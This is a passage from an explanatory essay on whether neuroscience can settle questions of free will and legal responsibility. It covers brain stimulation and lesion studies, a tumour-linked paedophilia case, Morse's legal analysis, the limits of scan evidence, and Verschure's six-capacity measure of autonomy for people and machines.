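Surgeons sometimes stimulate a patient's brain with a weak current to find out which areas they must not damage. *Functional organization of human supplementary motor cortex studied by electrical stimulation* (Fried et al., 1991) describes such stimulation in 13 people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. At some sites, the current made patients feel an urge to move a particular body part, or feel that it was about to move. A stronger current at the same site sometimes produced movement.

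In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery for tumours. When the current reached certain parietal areas, patients reported wanting to move a hand, an arm or a foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although sensors detected no activity in their muscles. When the researchers stimulated the premotor cortex, which is further forward, patients moved but firmly denied it.

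Because the researchers produced the activity themselves, these results are better evidence of causes than recordings made before a button press. They show that activity in one area can make people feel they have moved when they haven't, while activity in another can make them move without feeling that they have. Like Wegner's experiment, they show that this feeling can be mistaken, but they don't show that it usually is.

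Moving a patient's arm with a current is a clear case of bypassing, but an artificial urge is harder to judge. If a current made a man want to hit the surgeon and he did, it would matter whether he could have held back. Neither experiment tested how strong an urge patients could resist.

### Losing the will to act, or the sense of having acted

People with akinetic mutism are awake and not paralysed, but they hardly move or speak. In alien limb syndrome, a limb moves without the person feeling that they are moving it. For example, one hand may undo the buttons the other has just fastened. Darby, Joutsa and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of free will*, studied 28 cases of akinetic mutism and 50 of alien limb syndrome, each caused by damage to a limited part of the brain. The location of the damage varied widely, even among people with the same syndrome.

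Darby and colleagues therefore looked for connections between these places, using scans of healthy people to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with that of each damaged spot. The lesions that caused akinetic mutism all belonged to a network connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Those that caused alien limb syndrome belonged to another network, connected to the precuneus, which is further back. The researchers also examined lesions that caused similar physical impairments without affecting the will to act or the sense of having acted, and these lesions did not show the same pattern.

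The study is good evidence that wanting to act and recognising an action as one's own depend on different networks. However, the researchers inferred each patient's damaged connections from data on other people's brains. The patients also had problems with movement, as senior author Michael Fox points out in *Free Thinking* (2018), a news release from BIDMC, the Boston hospital where he worked. Nobody knows whether the same networks matter for moral decisions.

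A scan might one day help to show whether a particular movement was intentional. *Alien limb syndrome*, a review, describes a patient with a degenerative brain disease whose motor areas were active both when she moved her hand deliberately and when it moved against her will. Her inferior frontal gyrus, towards the side of the frontal lobe, was active only during the unwanted movements. But *A Critical Review of Alien Limb-Related Phenomena* finds that the few fMRI studies of the syndrome have contradictory results. The studies are also very small, and one of the larger ones, with ten patients, included some who did not have an alien limb.

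A patient whose alien hand knocks over a vase is not to blame for breaking it. But if she knows that the hand grabs things, she may be to blame for carrying a pan of boiling water past a child. Nobody would blame a man with full akinetic mutism for failing to pull a drowning child from a pond. But a man with less damage might have acted if someone had shouted at him, and no scan can show whether it is fair to expect him to act without the shout.

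### The schoolteacher with a tumour

*Right Orbitofrontal Tumor With Pedophilia Symptom and Constructional Apraxia Sign* (Burns and Swerdlow, 2003) describes a 40-year-old American schoolteacher who began collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He had long been interested in pornography but reported no earlier attraction to children. A court convicted him and let him enter a treatment programme instead of going to prison, but the programme expelled him for propositioning staff and other patients. The evening before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache.

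A scan showed a large tumour displacing the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps regulate social behaviour. After surgeons removed it, his sexual urges subsided. He completed a treatment programme and eventually returned home. Some months later the headaches came back and he secretly started collecting pornography again. The tumour had regrown, and a second operation stopped the behaviour again.

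This is only one patient, but doctors could compare his behaviour with and without the tumour more than once. The treatment programme might explain his first improvement, but not why he relapsed when the tumour returned and improved again when surgeons removed it. So the tumour very probably affected his behaviour, though the case does not show how. It may have given him a new desire or weakened his ability to resist one he already had.

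The patient knew that his actions were wrong and tried to hide them. This suggests that he could still understand reasons and adjust his behaviour to avoid being caught. But a person may be able to choose when to give in to a desire without being able to resist it indefinitely. His control may also have deteriorated. By the time he reached the hospital, he was propositioning the women who examined him and did not seem to care that he had urinated on himself.

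Morse (2008), in *Determinism and the Death of Folk Psychology*, groups paedophilia with addiction and compulsive gambling as "disorders of desire". People with these disorders act intentionally to satisfy a craving, so their behaviour is unlike a tremor. Morse compares them with someone who kills an innocent person because a gunman threatens to kill her if she refuses. She also acts intentionally, but the law may excuse her if most people would find the threat extremely hard to resist. Whether a craving should excuse someone in the same way is a moral and legal question.

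Suppose another man has the same desires and finds them just as hard to resist, but has a healthy-looking brain. If the difficulty excuses the teacher, it seems it should excuse this man too. The tumour would then matter mainly as evidence that the teacher found his desires hard to resist. Some people will feel that it also matters because the desires came from the tumour and were foreign to the teacher's character. This could justify treating the two men differently, although the other man did not choose his desires either. The tumour does matter to what should happen next, since surgeons can remove it.

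### Why a scan seldom settles a legal case

Morse says that no doctrine of civil or criminal law uses free will as a criterion. When lawyers say that a defendant lacked free will, they usually mean that he did not act intentionally, could not reason properly or was under compulsion. The evidence for these conditions comes largely from what people do and say. A man who waits until a guard has left before stealing a watch has shown that he can respond to at least one reason for holding back, whatever his brain looks like.

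Under the law, it also matters whether a person had a general capacity for rationality at the time. This is different from whether he used it, since sensible people often act foolishly. Weak activity in someone's frontal lobes on a scan during a test of self-control may show that he did not restrain himself, but it does not show that he would have been unable to if he had had a better reason.

Another difficulty is that most brain research compares groups. Suppose people with seriously impaired self-control score lower on some brain measure than other people, by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 66 percent of each group correctly. If 200 of 1,000 defendants were impaired, about 131 of them would fall below the cut-off, but so would about 276 of the 800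 others. A defendant with a score below the cut-off would have about a 32 percent chance of being impaired. The score would be some evidence, since 20 percent of all the defendants were impaired, but far from enough to decide his case.

Group averages are more useful when a court makes a rule for a whole group. In *People v. Taylor* (2025), the Michigan Supreme Court ended mandatory life sentences without parole for people who were 19 or 20 at the time of a murder, partly because of research on how the brain develops at that age. The court did not have to find that any particular defendant had an immature brain. Judges must now consider each young offender individually before imposing that sentence, and the research cannot show which ones had poor control.

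Timing is also a problem, because experts usually scan a defendant months or years after the crime. In the meantime he may have stopped drinking, started medication or suffered a head injury in prison. A large, slow-growing tumour was probably there some time earlier, so doctors can sometimes infer that he had it at the time of the crime. It is much harder to infer his earlier brain activity from a scan taken during a task, because that activity can change with mood, tiredness or effort.

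Even a perfect record of the defendant's brain during the crime would not settle how much incapacity should excuse someone, a question Morse thinks science cannot answer. Two experts could agree that a man found it twice as hard as most people to control his temper and still disagree about whether to blame him.

### Trying to measure free will

If control comes in degrees, researchers might be able to measure it. One proposal, which ArtsJournal excerpts, is for a "freedom quotient" modelled on intelligence testing. A much more detailed proposal appeared in November 2026, when the psychobiologist Paul Verschure published two papers on what he calls responsible autonomy. Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, argues that free will consists of six capacities, which people and machines can have to different degrees. Ruvid's *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío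 de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a news release from a network of Spanish universities, explains them with the example of a woman who finds a wallet on her way to work:

| Capacity | What she does |
|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Imagines the owner discovering the loss |
| Endogenous drive | Considers her own needs, such as getting to work on time |
| Leeway | Thinks of several options, such as finding the owner or going to the police |
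| Normative self-governance | Works out what others expect and holds back from breaking the rules |
| Diachronic integrity | Acts in keeping with her long-standing values |
| Experiential ownership | Recognises the decision as her own |

*The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (Verschure, 2026), the companion paper, describes how a brain might do this. A process generates possible courses of action, selects one and checks it against several thresholds. If the selected action fails a check, the process generates more options. On this account, an act is free to the degree that it results from the agent's own process, as measured by conditions on all six capacities. The result is a profile rather than a single score, and too much of a capacity can be as bad as too little.

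The measure of diachronic integrity, which covers keeping to a course of action, gives an idea of the mathematics:

integrity = (J/J_max) × ((B₀ − B_J)/B₀) × K

- *J* is the number of steps the agent thinks ahead, and *J_max* is the most it could manage.
- *B₀* is how evenly its attention is spread over the options at the start, from 0 for a single option to 1 for an even spread. *B_J* is the same measure at the end.
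- *K* is how coherent the process remains, which can be taken here as a number from 0 to 1.

If the woman thinks six steps ahead out of ten, narrows the spread from 0.9 to 0.3 and has a coherence of 0.8, her score is 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.8, or about 0.32. If the spread does not narrow, the score is zero.

In Verschure's test, called ESRA, the tester starts by assuming that a system has neither autonomy nor responsibility. The tester then interferes with the internal process behind each capacity and checks whether that process changes as predicted before the behaviour does. A system cannot pass on good behaviour alone. If researchers cannot read the relevant process precisely enough, the verdict is "not identified". That would probably be a common result for human defendants, because a living brain is much harder to inspect and alter than an artificial system. Nobody has yet run the full test on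 any person or machine, and Verschure's profiles of conditions such as addiction and psychosis are predictions.

Ruvid reports that Verschure thinks free will exists and can be quantified. Verschure is more cautious in his own papers. He writes that he is not trying to prove that free will exists, and that claiming to settle a metaphysical debate empirically would be a category error. He reconstructs free will as a set of capacities and drops the idea of an uncaused choice. He also accepts determinism, so an incompatibilist could agree with every score and still say that nobody is free.

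Verschure denies that he has changed the subject, saying that his six capacities come from the philosophical record and can be used wherever the ordinary notion of free will was. The wallet example casts doubt on this. If the woman is so honest that she thinks only of handing the wallet in at the nearest police station, *B₀* is zero, so she has no leeway and Verschure sets her integrity at zero. Yet many people would call her act free, and so would Kane if she had made herself honest through earlier choices.

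Manipulation raises the opposite doubt. Verschure acknowledges that an indoctrinated or manipulated agent could pass his test, because it measures capacities and not how the agent acquired them. Pereboom's Professor Plum, whom neuroscientists programmed to reason selfishly, might therefore do well. Verschure thinks the test can already detect crude cases, in which an imposed norm displaces the agent's own. He leaves to future research whether a further test could detect a norm installed so thoroughly that the agent treats it as her own.

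Verschure's test therefore measures capacities that he has chosen to stand for freedom. The test could still be useful. Psychologists can check an intelligence test by seeing whether it predicts how well children do at school, and they could check a measure of control by seeing whether it predicts who keeps resolutions or resists temptation. Such predictions could not show whether it also measures freedom, because compatibilists and incompatibilists can expect people to behave in the same ways. Verschure says his theory provides no account of moral desert or legal liability, so a court with a defendant's complete profile would still have to decide whether he deserved punishment.
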